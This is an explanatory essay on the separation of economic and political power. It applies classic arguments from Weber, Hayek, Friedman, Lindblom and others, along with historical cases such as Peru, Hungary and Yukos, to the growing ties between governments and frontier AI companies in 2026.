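# The separation of economic and political power, and the merging of states with AI companies

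## What does it mean to separate economic from political power?

In many free societies, most large fortunes and firms do not answer to the government, and money should not buy control of it. This is the separation of economic and political power. Its defenders believe that people are safer when no single group controls both their livelihoods and the police. This old issue has taken a new form as governments and the companies that build advanced AI form closer ties through military contracts, government shareholdings, favours to national firms and AI money in politics.

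Two American companies that sell to the military show how much dependence on government contracts can vary. In September 2017 Google signed a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Employees protested, and in June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google executives had played the work down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) revealed that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger sum was only about 0.2 per cent of the 2017 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so Google could give up the work without serious financial harm.

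HII, the largest American shipbuilder, could not do the same. It has private shareholders, but the US Navy provides 81% of its revenue, or about $10 billion out of $12.5 billion, according to HII's *2025 Annual Report*. The government can generally cancel its contracts with little or no notice, and HII has no other buyer for a half-built American aircraft carrier. The Navy also depends on HII, which is the only company currently able to build, refuel or retire its nuclear-powered carriers. HII routinely argues with the government over prices and delays, but it cannot realistically stop working for the Navy.

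### Two kinds of power

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance, and described the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites both definitions before discussing AI companies, and together they suggest a way to distinguish economic from political power. Economic power is the ability to get others to act by controlling money, jobs, goods or technology they need. Political power is the ability to make and enforce binding rules, ultimately backed by the state's force. A bank has economic power because it can refuse people loans, for example, but it has to go through a court to have bailiffs collect a debt.

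One organisation can hold both economic and political power. By the 19th century the British East India Company, a trading business, had a private army and a structure of government, and collected taxes.

Economic and political power are separate when holders of wealth can refuse the government without being ruined, and the government can refuse them. The two sides can still deal with each other, since governments need suppliers and firms need courts and roads. They have merged when one side, or both, can no longer refuse the other. Merger is a matter of degree and does not require state ownership. For example, the shipbuilder HII and the Navy have gone a long way towards merging, even though HII's shares trade on the stock exchange.

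Private wealth is independent of the state when an owner can pay for a hostile newspaper or refuse a minister's request without losing the business. The state is independent of private wealth when ministers can tax a rich person, or give the contract to somebody else, without losing office or disrupting public services. Either kind of independence can fail while the other holds. *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, by the political scientist Ian Bremmer, contrasts China, where technology firms serve the Communist Party's goals, with the United States, where a handful of technology firms and their leaders have growing influence over public policy. In Bremmer's judgement, the two systems are converging in practice. The contrast is useful because a remedy for one failure can cause the other. A state that gains enough power to stop billionaires from controlling its policy may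 also be able to make their companies serve its goals.

### Degrees of closeness

Governments can become closely involved with a firm in many ways. The list below orders them roughly by how directly officials can steer the firm's decisions.

| Form | What the government can do | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Set rules for every firm in a field | A health inspector can close any restaurant that breaks hygiene rules |
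| Purchase | Place orders or withhold them | The US Navy buys aircraft carriers from HII |
| Subsidy | Pay for something the firm might not otherwise do | The European Union pays farmers under its Common Agricultural Policy |
| Licence with conditions | Let a firm operate only on stated terms | Britain licenses its main commercial television channel on condition that it broadcasts news |
| Shareholding | Take a share of profits and, often, vote | The French state has long held about 15% of the carmaker Renault |
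| Veto right | Block certain decisions | A "golden share", a tiny holding with special rights, lets the British government block changes to the rules that keep the arms maker BAE Systems under British control |
| Full ownership | Choose the managers and set their aims | The French state owns the whole of the electricity company EDF |

The order is only a rough guide to dependence. The French state owns part of Renault and the Navy owns none of HII, but Renault could probably turn down a French minister more easily than HII could turn down an admiral, because Renault sells cars to millions of people. Similarly, the size of the stake that the US government took in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 is weak evidence of Intel's dependence unless we know what else Intel needs from the government.

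Rich people and companies can also use their wealth to gain political power. Lobbying is the mildest way to do this. American drug makers lobbied Congress over a 2003 law that barred Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, from negotiating drug prices. Donations can bring more influence because a candidate can come to need them. According to Bremmer, Elon Musk, whose fortune came mostly from cars and rockets, spent nearly $300 million to help Donald Trump return to office in 2024. Some rich people take office themselves, as the banker Andrew Mellon did when he ran the US Treasury from 1921 to 1932. Political scientists use the term "state capture" for cases where private interests shape the state's rules and decisions for their own gain.

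A state can also come to rely on a single supplier without anyone lobbying for it. In 2022, Musk's company SpaceX used its Starlink satellites to keep Ukraine online during the Russian invasion. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval targets. Musk refused, fearing escalation, and according to Bremmer even the Pentagon could not change his mind. Musk could make this decision without holding government office because there was no second satellite network.

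### Who can refuse whom, and at what cost?

The practical test in all these cases is whether the state and a firm can refuse each other's demands, and how much they would lose by refusing. The test covers only demands that general law does not settle, such as a new contract term, a request to drop a critic or a plea for a tax exemption. Nobody can lawfully refuse to pay tax or obey a safety rule, and a firm that complies with laws that bind everyone has not thereby merged with the state. The loss depends mostly on the alternatives, so refusing is easier for a firm with many customers or a government with three suppliers. It also depends on how long replacement takes. A ministry might replace its office software within a year or two, while replacing a nuclear shipyard could take decades.

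Google passed the test easily in 2018. HII and the Navy both fail it, although the Navy may have an alternative in public shipyards. The government periodically reconsiders whether those yards should refuel its carriers, and HII warns shareholders that a capable public yard would badly hurt its position. In the Starlink case, Musk could refuse Ukraine with little loss to himself, while Ukraine had almost no way to refuse him.

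The answer can also change over time for the same company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that by spring 2026 Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but this time management did not give way. Google could argue that refusing such terms carried significant legal and business risks. The Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic, the AI company that did refuse, a supply-chain risk, a finding that can shut a supplier out of government contracts and those of other contractors. Refusing had clearly become riskier since 2018, but this does not prove that Google was unable to refuse. Its managers told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a firm wants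 a contract or is afraid to decline it.

Separating economic from political power is related to two better-known ideas, the separation of powers and antitrust, but differs from both. The separation of powers divides political power among a legislature, an executive and courts, so that judges can overrule ministers. A state could do that and still own every factory in the country. Antitrust law concerns a firm's power to raise prices or shut out rivals in its market. Ten arms makers might compete hard for a single ministry's orders without raising any antitrust concern, yet none of them could risk offending the ministry. The two issues overlap where a government is the main customer. HII's lack of a rival in nuclear carriers gives it market power and also prevents the Navy from taking its orders elsewhere.

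### How firms and states strengthen or weaken each other

Singh and Reuel ask whether each action by a state or technology company adds to the other's power or takes from it. They criticise much writing on technology companies for treating the relationship as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In their framework, a state can strengthen or weaken firms, and firms can strengthen or weaken a state. The means may be political (rules, propaganda, diplomacy), economic (money and trade) or technical (control of chips, data centres and models).

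They illustrate each possibility with one case. The second Trump administration strengthened firms when it repealed its predecessor's order on AI safety and promoted Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure by 2029. The European Union weakens firms with enforceable rules such as the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek strengthens the Chinese state because its models censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and Chinese government services have adopted them. Meta, the owner of Facebook, weakened the American state when Russian operators used its platforms to interfere in the 2016 election.

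The Meta case is the weakest of these examples. The operators were Russian, and Singh and Reuel admit they cannot easily tell whether a company means to undermine a state or is only a channel for someone else. They also offer no measure of how much power an action adds or removes.

A company that helps with state surveillance makes the government stronger at first, but over time the government may come to depend on the company's technology to govern. Singh and Reuel acknowledge this limitation and leave it for later research. The refusal test is useful here because a state and a firm that keep strengthening each other may both gain power over everyone else while each loses the ability to leave, and a tally of who strengthened whom would include only the gains.

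Theine and Bettin (2026) argue in *Becoming a State Project* that states are beginning to adopt the survival and dominance of particular AI firms as their own goals. Earlier internet platforms tried to get around the state, they write, whereas frontier AI firms seek its contracts and patronage.

### The frontier AI industry in late 2026

Frontier AI companies are the few that build the most capable general AI models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Musk's SpaceXAI. Their compute, the specialised chips that train and run the models, sets them apart. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million, with the other three in between. These estimates have wide margins of error,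 and Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. According to Epoch AI, those four and Meta owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that wanted to pressure OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore also pressure their cloud providers.

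Large technology companies are investing sums on the scale of state budgets. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to invest up to $828 billion in buildings, equipment and other capital in 2026, according to the tally in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). American defence spending for the fiscal year is roughly $1 trillion. In the third quarter, all of these companies except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. OpenAI, which mostly rents its computing capacity, has committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

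Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public gives the closest view of a single developer. Revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times the figure a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion, and third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Theine and Bettin trace the industry's concentration partly to a business that loses money on what it sells. Anthropic no longer fits that description well, since it made an operating profit in the first half, excluding share-based pay and some large paper losses. It also had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, so it does not depend on one buyer as HII does. Its weak point is that it must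 pay its fixed bills even if customers leave.

Governments want these models for economic growth, public services, intelligence and war. Hacking is the clearest example of the military interest. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which an AI model attacked six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. States can use such a tool to break into other people's systems, which gives states without one reason to worry about their own.

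Few states can build their own advanced AI models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, are a partial substitute. The model in the Firefox test was one of them. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models in the first part of the year. A government that lost access to the leading companies' models could use an open-weight model instead if it had the chips to run it.

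## Why might the separation protect people?

The refusal test shows how far a state and a firm have merged, but not why this should matter to most people, who hold no office and own no major business. The classic defences of separation come from writers who disagreed about much, including socialism. Most of them argued that people with little money or influence are safer when the rich and the rulers can obstruct each other.

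### Two hierarchies or one

Weber's essay "Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany" (1918, in his *Political Writings*) asked what would happen if private capitalism disappeared. Some German intellectuals hoped this would free industrial workers, but Weber expected it to make them even less free. Every big army, party, bank or factory relies on permanent, trained officials who follow rules and obey superiors. If the state takes over a factory, the factory still needs managers, and they become part of the state bureaucracy. Once such officials run the supply of basic necessities, nobody can do without them, so they are almost impossible to remove.

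Under capitalism the state has one such hierarchy and private firms have others. These can work against one another, which keeps each of them in check. A worker in a dispute with a private employer can seek help from an authority with its own reasons to oppose the employer. Weber thought that miners and railwaymen employed by the Prussian state lived much as private employees did but were less free, because they had no hope of winning a fight with the state bureaucracy and no outside power to call on. Without private capitalism, everyone would be in their position. Weber likened the result to ancient Egypt, but thought it would be more rational and so harder to escape.

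Weber asserted his claim about the miners without giving evidence. His argument also assumes that the state is willing to oppose employers. If the mine owners control the ministry, private ownership gives a miner no ally there, so the check works only if the state and employers are independent of each other. Weber did not rely on this check alone. His essay's main proposal was a parliament strong enough to supervise officials, and a country with such a parliament could probably own its railways without becoming like ancient Egypt. He was describing the end of *all* private capitalism, and his argument weakens as more employers remain outside the state.

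### Many employers and many backers

Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) considers how merging economic and political power would affect someone who needs a job. In a competitive economy, an employer has power over people only because he offers better terms than anyone else, and they can leave, though they may lose a lot by doing so. A state that owned all property could decide what a particular person earns and where she lives, which no owner can do while property is divided among many who act independently.

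Hayek argued that nationalisation creates a power that nobody held before, rather than merely transferring power from capitalists to the public. His reason was that a hundred separate boards of directors cannot decide one person's fate unless they collude. He thought a millionaire has far less power over a neighbour he employs than the lowest official who can decide whether that neighbour may work at all. He also argued that a member of a small religious minority is freer owning no property, if fellow believers own some and can hire her, than owning a nominal share in property that everyone owns. He opened one chapter with Leon Trotsky's 1937 remark that where the state is the only employer, opposition means slow starvation.

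The comparison with the millionaire is less convincing in a town where one man owns the only mine, the houses and the shop. Hayek's conclusion holds only if people can go to other employers who act independently. It is also about planning a whole economy, and doesn't apply to state help that leaves people with other employers. Hayek accepted that a rich society could guarantee everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing, and he thought the case for state help with insurance against sickness and accidents was very strong.

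The American economist Milton Friedman applied this reasoning to dissent in the first chapter of *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Dissent costs money, because someone has to pay for the printing, the hall and the staff. Friedman argued that political freedom needs centres of power largely independent of each other. He thought political power tends to concentrate, but a market can spread economic power widely, so that it can offset political power. In a shorter statement published by the Hoover Institution, he said that if the same people hold both kinds of power, only their goodwill protects everyone else.

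Under capitalism, Friedman wrote, radicals need to persuade only a few rich people to fund them. Friedrich Engels, who came from a family of cotton manufacturers, supported Karl Marx for years. In a fully socialist country, someone who wanted to campaign for capitalism would have to get the money from the government, then buy paper from a government factory and hire a hall from a government agency. Friedman did not think private enterprise was enough to make a country free, and named Fascist Italy and Franco's Spain as unfree countries that had it. He also admitted that his examples could not prove the general claim.

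Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dissenting newspaper needs one backer, and that 20 possible backers decide independently, each with a 10% chance of saying yes. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the newspaper has an 88% chance of getting funded. If the government frightens off 15 of the backers, the remaining five give it a 41% chance. If all 20 answer to one authority, there is only one decision, and the chance is 10%. It would be lower still if that authority were the government, which has more reason than a stranger to refuse its critics.

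The decline is slow at first. With ten backers left, the newspaper still succeeds 65% of the time, so a government could intimidate half the country's rich before dissent suffered very badly. After that, each lost backer lowers the newspaper's chance of success by more than the one before.

The same arithmetic is less favorable to Friedman if the newspaper campaigns for a heavy tax on large fortunes, and each backer's probability of saying yes is therefore only 0.005. The chance that at least one of twenty independent backers says yes is then about 10%, no better than the first newspaper's chance with the single authority. So having many rich people protects the kinds of dissent that at least some of them can tolerate.

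*Dissent* magazine published a broader objection, *Ideology and Utopia in Milton Friedman*, which concludes that Friedman's thesis is so imprecise that evidence may not be able to prove or disprove it. It also cites Japan, Norway and France, all democracies whose governments had tried "indicative" planning for years, setting targets for industry without ordering firms to meet them. These examples challenge the view that each step towards state direction takes away some political freedom. They are weaker evidence against the argument about backers, because a French industrialist could still pay for an opposition newspaper.

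### Wealth that can leave

An older argument concerns rulers who want to seize wealth but cannot. The economist Albert Hirschman revived it in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), a history of the political case for capitalism before capitalism had triumphed. He relied mainly on Montesquieu, who wrote *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). Medieval kings had repeatedly robbed Jewish merchants. Montesquieu believed, wrongly according to later historians, that these merchants responded by inventing the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let traders move money abroad without moving coins.

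A king can raise revenue by seizing an estate, because land can't be moved, but a fortune in bills of exchange is hard to find and its owner can send it abroad if threatened. A king who tries to seize it gains little and loses the trade as well, so even a greedy ruler has an interest in moderation. The argument was attractive because it did not depend on rulers or merchants being virtuous. *Political economy*, a scholarly account of the period's thought, notes that Montesquieu expected the rule of commerce to favour moderate government even though entrepreneurs were often selfish.

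How well this protects wealth depends on how easily its owner can move it. The protection is strong for a banker and weak for the owner of a mine, and a data centre is more like a mine. It reaches the poor only indirectly, when the arbitrary rule that scares off merchants would have hurt everyone. Hirschman also warned that if the economy is too delicate for a prince to disturb, someone can argue that the people must not disturb it either, and use this to justify suppressing strikes or limiting the vote.

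### When money buys office

Weber saw danger from business as well as from the state. Some Germans wanted to replace a parliament of parties with one of occupational bodies, partly to reduce the influence of money. Weber predicted that whoever financed the elections to those bodies would influence them, that people with a stake in important matters would settle them behind closed doors, and that cunning businessmen would benefit most.

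The American philosopher Michael Walzer developed a general theory of this problem in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Societies distribute many kinds of goods, such as money, public office, education and medical care, and people have different reasons for thinking that someone ought to have each one. A clever trader may keep her profit, but it gives her no claim to be a judge. Walzer accepted considerable inequality in how each good is distributed, but he objected to *dominance*, when people can use one good to get all the others. Radical Philosophy's review of the book points out that this can happen in either direction, since the rich can buy offices and officials can take charge of economic life. Knoll, in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, reads the theory as a defence of equal freedom from domination, which brings it close to Weber's concern for the miners.

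One of Walzer's cases was the town of Pullman, which the railway-carriage maker George Pullman built for his workers near Chicago in the 1880s. Pullman owned the houses, the shops and the church, and he governed the town without an election. Walzer argued that money can buy a house or a factory but should not buy the right to govern a town. He then applied the same argument to the factory and concluded that workers should have a say in governing it too, which is much further than Friedman would have gone.

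Walzer's remedy was to block certain exchanges, so that nobody can sell a vote, a verdict or an official decision. Ronald Dworkin, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, replied that the most important way wealth influences politics is by buying television time. Nobody sells a vote in that transaction. Walzer wanted to base the limits of each sphere on a society's shared understandings, but Americans disagree about whether buying television time amounts to buying office.

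The American political philosopher John Rawls thought the fortunes themselves were part of the problem. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he argued that political liberties must have "fair value", meaning that people with similar talent and motivation should have roughly equal chances of influencing policy and winning office, whatever their class. Equal votes will not secure this if a small group controls most productive property. Many readers had assumed that capitalism with a generous welfare state would satisfy Rawls's principles. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Property-Owning Democracy*, he later called this a misunderstanding and admitted that he had encouraged it. A welfare state supplements people's incomes afterwards and can leave ownership unchanged. Rawls's alternative, a "property-owning democracy", spreads capital and education widely from the start,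 for example through inheritance taxes.

Rawls also thought a liberal form of socialism could be just. Under it, private owners would not control the main means of production, but firms would still compete in markets and people would keep their political rights. He rejected a command economy under a single party. If he was right, Hayek overstated the importance of *private* property, and the protection comes from having many centres of decision that the government does not command.

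Spreading property creates more possible backers, and more of them might support a tax on large fortunes, but it also makes each backer weaker, which is a problem for Friedman's argument. The owner of three shops probably cannot fight a ministry in court for ten years, as a billionaire can. Much depends on how the government spreads property. An inheritance tax with published rates gives ministers little to bargain with, whereas a power to break up particular fortunes would give them a great deal.

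### Firms that do not need to lobby

The political scientist Charles Lindblom disputed the assumption that an elected government can refuse business at all. He pointed out in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that managers in a market economy decide what to produce, where to build and how many people to hire. A government can forbid them to do things but cannot order them to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Because voters punish governments for unemployment, ministers who want to stay in office give business much of what it wants, often before business asks. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. Menninger (2022), in *Political Science and the Corporation*, quotes his conclusion that the large private corporation does not fit into democratic theory.

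In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland sees the same relationship between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a car factory in 2022. Brandenburg wanted the jobs, and Musk could have built elsewhere, so the state let Tesla build most of the plant on provisional permits before granting final environmental approval.

This is the mechanism Montesquieu described, except that capital flees an elected government that raises taxes instead of a grasping king. Lindblom's argument also exposes a gap in Hayek's. Hayek counted only power that someone consciously uses, so in his view capitalists as a group had no power unless they colluded. But firms can defeat a tax without colluding. If each cancels its own investment because of the new rate, the result is the same as if they had agreed to do it. Hayek could answer that nobody can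 aim this reaction at a particular dissenter, as he feared a planning board could. That is a good answer on behalf of the dissenter, but it does not help a majority that wants the tax.

Mitchell's *Conspicuous Corporation* agrees that money, mobility and connections favour business, but finds that business often loses policy fights. American Affairs cites a study by Mark A. Smith of more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. These findings count against a strong reading of Lindblom, but not decisively, because counting policy fights leaves out the proposals that ministers never dared to make.

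Lindblom did not want to merge the two kinds of power. He compared market democracies with communist states, whose rulers, according to The New York Review of Books' account of the book, claimed to know the correct answers and so could ignore what their subjects wanted. He also observed that democracy had arisen only in countries with market economies. His criticism is compatible with Friedman's claim that markets are necessary for freedom, but it weakens the idea that markets leave an elected government free to choose its policy.

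### One elite

The sociologist C. Wright Mills doubted that business and government were still run by separate groups of people. Most American political scientists in the 1950s were pluralists, who saw politics as a contest among many interest groups with no permanent winner. Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that a small circle at the top of the corporations, the government and the armed forces made the decisions that mattered. In his account, corporate executives had joined the political leadership during the New Deal of the 1930s and had dominated it since the Second World War. In 1953, for instance, the president of General Motors became secretary of defence.

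According to the textbook *Sociocultural Systems*, Mills thought that large institutions had centralised decisions and given them to men with similar backgrounds, mostly from the top third of the income scale. He did not allege a conspiracy, but the pattern he described undermines the assumption of independence in all the earlier arguments. Suppose that the newspaper's 20 backers belong to the same clubs and that, half the time, they effectively make a single decision. The newspaper's chance then falls from 88% to 49%, even without any government intimidation.

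The political scientist Robert Dahl answered in 1958 that showing who holds the top posts does not prove that a ruling elite exists. One has to show that the same group keeps winning disputed decisions, and Mills had mostly studied posts and careers. The elite he described has also changed. American Affairs reports that the network of large American companies became much less cohesive as banks lost their central place in it, and that in the 1990s and 2000s business leaders spent less and less time meeting each other and coordinating political strategy. Mills's claim about the 1950s therefore cannot be treated as a law about capitalism, but it is still a good reason not to rely on a simple count of owners.

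### Who may start an organisation

In *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*, North, Wallis and Weingast reject a more basic assumption, that wealth is a separate force that can balance the state. In their account, most societies since the first states have kept order by restricting who may own land, trade or form an organisation. These restrictions create rents, which are income above what people could earn in open competition. Powerful people share the rents and would lose them if fighting broke out, so they have a reason to keep the peace. The rich in such a society owe their fortunes to political privilege and belong to the ruling coalition, so a poor dissenter should expect little help from them.

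A few societies have moved to what North and colleagues call open access, in which nearly anyone may found a company or a party. New competitors erode old privileges in both business and politics. *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), by North and colleagues, argues that openness in each system depends on openness in the other, so a country cannot long combine an open economy with closed politics, or the reverse. Kling puts this starkly in *North, Weingast, and Wallis*, writing that either almost nobody may form an organisation that competes with powerful interests, or almost everybody may, with nothing in between.

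In early 19th-century New York, for example, a new bank needed a charter from the legislature, and the governing party favoured its friends. The banks were privately owned, but their owners were unlikely to finance the opposition. From 1838, any group that met published conditions could open a bank. In the newspaper illustration, this is like replacing a fixed list of 20 backers with one that anyone can join. If the government frightens off 15 backers, the newspaper's chance falls to 41%, but it recovers to 79% if ten newcomers who owe the government nothing join the list.

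The sharp division into two types is the weakest part of the theory, since many countries seem to have somewhat open markets and somewhat closed politics for decades. Its account of entry is more persuasive, and it changes Friedman's argument considerably, because private owners who depend on exclusive licences are not a counterweight to the government that grants them. Separation is still necessary under open access, since established firms will always ask the government to keep newcomers out, and access stays open only if officials can safely refuse.

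North and colleagues also hold that the successful countries opened both their political and economic systems within about 50 years. If so, it is hard to tell from their history which opening protected people. Cases where rulers took control of private fortunes, or the owners of fortunes took control of the state, are more informative.

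## What has been lost where wealth and government merged?

### Elections and civil liberties

Economists have tested Friedman's claim by sorting countries according to how free their politics and their economies are. A politically free country whose government controls most of the economy would contradict the claim, but a dictatorship with free markets would not, because Friedman never said that free markets were enough. Lawson and Clark (2010), in *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom*, looked for counterexamples in up to 123 countries, with data going back to 1970. They found relatively few and judged that the hypothesis holds up fairly well.

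The same pattern would appear if political freedom produced economic freedom. *Regime Stability and Economic Freedom* (2015) gives some reasons why it might: rulers who face competition have to adopt institutions that help most people, and checks and balances make it harder for firms to win special favours. The usual indices of economic freedom also count independent courts and secure property, which democracies tend to have anyway, so part of the correlation is probably double counting. A bigger problem is that these indices do not measure separation. Low tariffs and stable prices raise a country's score even if a shop owner there cannot safely fund the opposition.

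Singapore scores near the top for economic freedom, yet roughly four in five residents live in government-built flats, and the state investment company Temasek owns large stakes in many of the biggest local firms. Before the 1997 election, the prime minister, Goh Chok Tong, told voters that districts choosing the opposition would go to the back of the queue for housing renovation. A 1974 law required newspaper companies to issue special shares with 200 votes each on the hiring and firing of staff, and let the government decide who could hold them. Singaporeans got honest administration and fast growth, but the same party has won every election since 1959.

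Chile under Augusto Pinochet (1973–1990) combined extensive privatisation with a dictatorship that killed about 3,000 people. Chile then returned to democracy, as Friedman's admirers point out, but it is hard to credit free-market policies because Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay also returned to democracy in the same decade with quite different economic policies. Privatisation created new ties between wealth and government. Julio Ponce, then Pinochet's son-in-law, gained control of the formerly state-owned nitrate and lithium company SQM. Some 25 years after democracy returned, prosecutors uncovered SQM's secret payments to politicians of both left and right.

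Norway has extensive public ownership and very free politics. The state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and about a third of the value of the Oslo stock exchange. But Equinor sells its oil on a world market, and the ministry that votes the state's shares publishes its aims as an owner. Norway's enormous oil fund invests only abroad, so ministers can't use it to reward or punish Norwegian firms. Most Norwegians work for private employers, so Norway is better evidence against a general fear of public shareholdings than against Hayek's warning about a state that owns nearly everything.

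India fits Friedman's argument less well. From 1951 to 1991, firms there needed a licence to build or expand a large factory, but voters chose their governments in competitive elections. Democracy broke down in 1975, when Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties and her government withdrew its advertising from uncooperative newspapers, but returned within two years.

In *Political and Economic Freedom, and the Social Orders*, Kapás and Czeglédi defend a weaker version of the hypothesis. They argue that countries that already have open access, in North and colleagues' sense, need economic freedom to *keep* their political freedom, but that the hypothesis does not apply to closed societies. This version seems more plausible than the original, but it is harder to refute because a defender can classify a country that contradicts it as closed.

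### The price of a television channel

Peru in the 1990s provides unusually good evidence of how a government wins over the owners of private wealth, which averages across countries cannot show. Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief who ran the country in President Alberto Fujimori's name, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of news media. He kept careful records, filmed many of the meetings and made people sign contracts.

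In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to compare how much Montesinos paid to overcome different checks on the government. He paid the owner of a television channel about 100 times what he paid a judge or a politician. He spent five times as much on one channel as on all the opposition politicians he bribed. McMillan and Zoido inferred that he regarded the news media, especially television, as the strongest check on his power.

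Prices are an imperfect measure of this, because they also depend on how rich the seller is. The judges' bribes were between one and a half and four times their official salaries, but a few thousand dollars a month might not have swayed someone who owned a television channel. McMillan and Zoido make this point in a passage that Infospigot's *Monetizing Democracy* quotes. Prices also depend on how many people have to be bribed. Montesinos needed only a majority in Congress, but a single independent channel could broadcast what he was doing to the whole country, so each owner could hold out for more. This fits Friedman's argument about backers, since if a dissenter needs only one owner to agree, the ruler has to get every owner to refuse.

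Baruch Ivcher, the main shareholder of Channel 2, did not cooperate with the government. After his station reported on torture and illegal wiretapping, the government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship in 1997. Foreigners could not own television stations, so he lost control of the company to minority shareholders, who changed its coverage. The cable station Channel N stayed independent. In September 2000 it broadcast a film of Montesinos handing cash to an opposition congressman, and Fujimori's government fell about two months later.

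In Hungary, the government and media owners exchanged favours without explicit bribes. Szeidl and Szucs (2021) studied advertising and news coverage there in *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange*. A newspaper may carry a lot of state advertising simply because advertisers want to reach its readers, so their 2016 draft compared state-owned firms with private advertisers. Under right-wing governments, state firms spent a far larger share of their advertising budgets on friendly newspapers and billboards than private firms did. Szeidl and Szucs found no such difference under left-wing governments.

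To see what the government got in return, Szeidl and Szucs counted stories about corruption. A connected newspaper published fewer than an opposition newspaper until the connected paper's owner publicly fell out with the government, after which the difference disappeared. The paper's right-wing readers are unlikely to explain the earlier gap, since they were much the same people before and after the break. Szeidl and Szucs also tried to separate the effect of owners' political beliefs from that of exchanging favours, and concluded that both were important. That result depends on a model of how owners behave, so it is less secure than the simple comparisons.

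Lajos Simicska, who owned the daily *Magyar Nemzet*, was an old friend of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán. After they fell out in February 2015, Simicska could afford to keep the paper going as a critic of the government without state advertising. He closed it in April 2018, days after Orbán won another election. By then businessmen friendly to Orbán had bought much of the press, and later that year the owners of more than 400 outlets gave them to a single pro-government foundation. Simicska's case supports Friedman, because a rich man did pay for dissent for three years, but he had built his fortune with the help of the government he now opposed.

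### Owners who kept their property, and one who did not

Mikhail Khodorkovsky also owed his fortune to a government. In 1995 Boris Yeltsin's administration, short of cash before an election, borrowed from Russian banks and pledged shares in state companies as security. The state did not repay the loans, and the banks sold the shares, often to themselves. Khodorkovsky's bank ran the auction of the oil company Yukos, excluded a rival bid and obtained 78% of the company for about $310 million. By 2003 Yukos was worth more than $20 billion on the stock market.

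In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, financed opposition parties and complained of corruption in a televised meeting with President Vladimir Putin. Police arrested him that October. The tax authorities then demanded more than $20 billion from Yukos and in December 2004 auctioned its main production unit. A company registered days earlier won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company within the week. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

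Yukos had used shell companies to avoid tax, as other Russian oil firms had, so part of the claim against it may have been valid. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that the authorities had enforced the tax bills unfairly, but did not find proof of a political motive. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague went further in 2014, concluding that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt the company and awarding its former majority shareholders $50 billion. After Khodorkovsky's arrest, few other rich Russians financed a party without the Kremlin's approval. The state might have hesitated if he had been able to move his oil wells abroad, or if fewer Russians had thought he never deserved them.

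Nazi Germany is a harder case because most industrial firms stayed privately owned. But the regime drove Jewish owners out of their businesses, and established banks competed to finance the buyers. Historians still disagree about how much freedom the other owners kept.

Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that firms still had ample scope to choose what to produce and where to invest, despite rationing and licensing. Even for war projects, the state usually offered firms a choice of contracts instead of using force, partly because it believed private owners would work more efficiently. Schanetzky, in *Big Steel and World War II*, notes that several recent studies also find less coercion than historians had often assumed, though he adds that firms' freedom to act shrank during the war.

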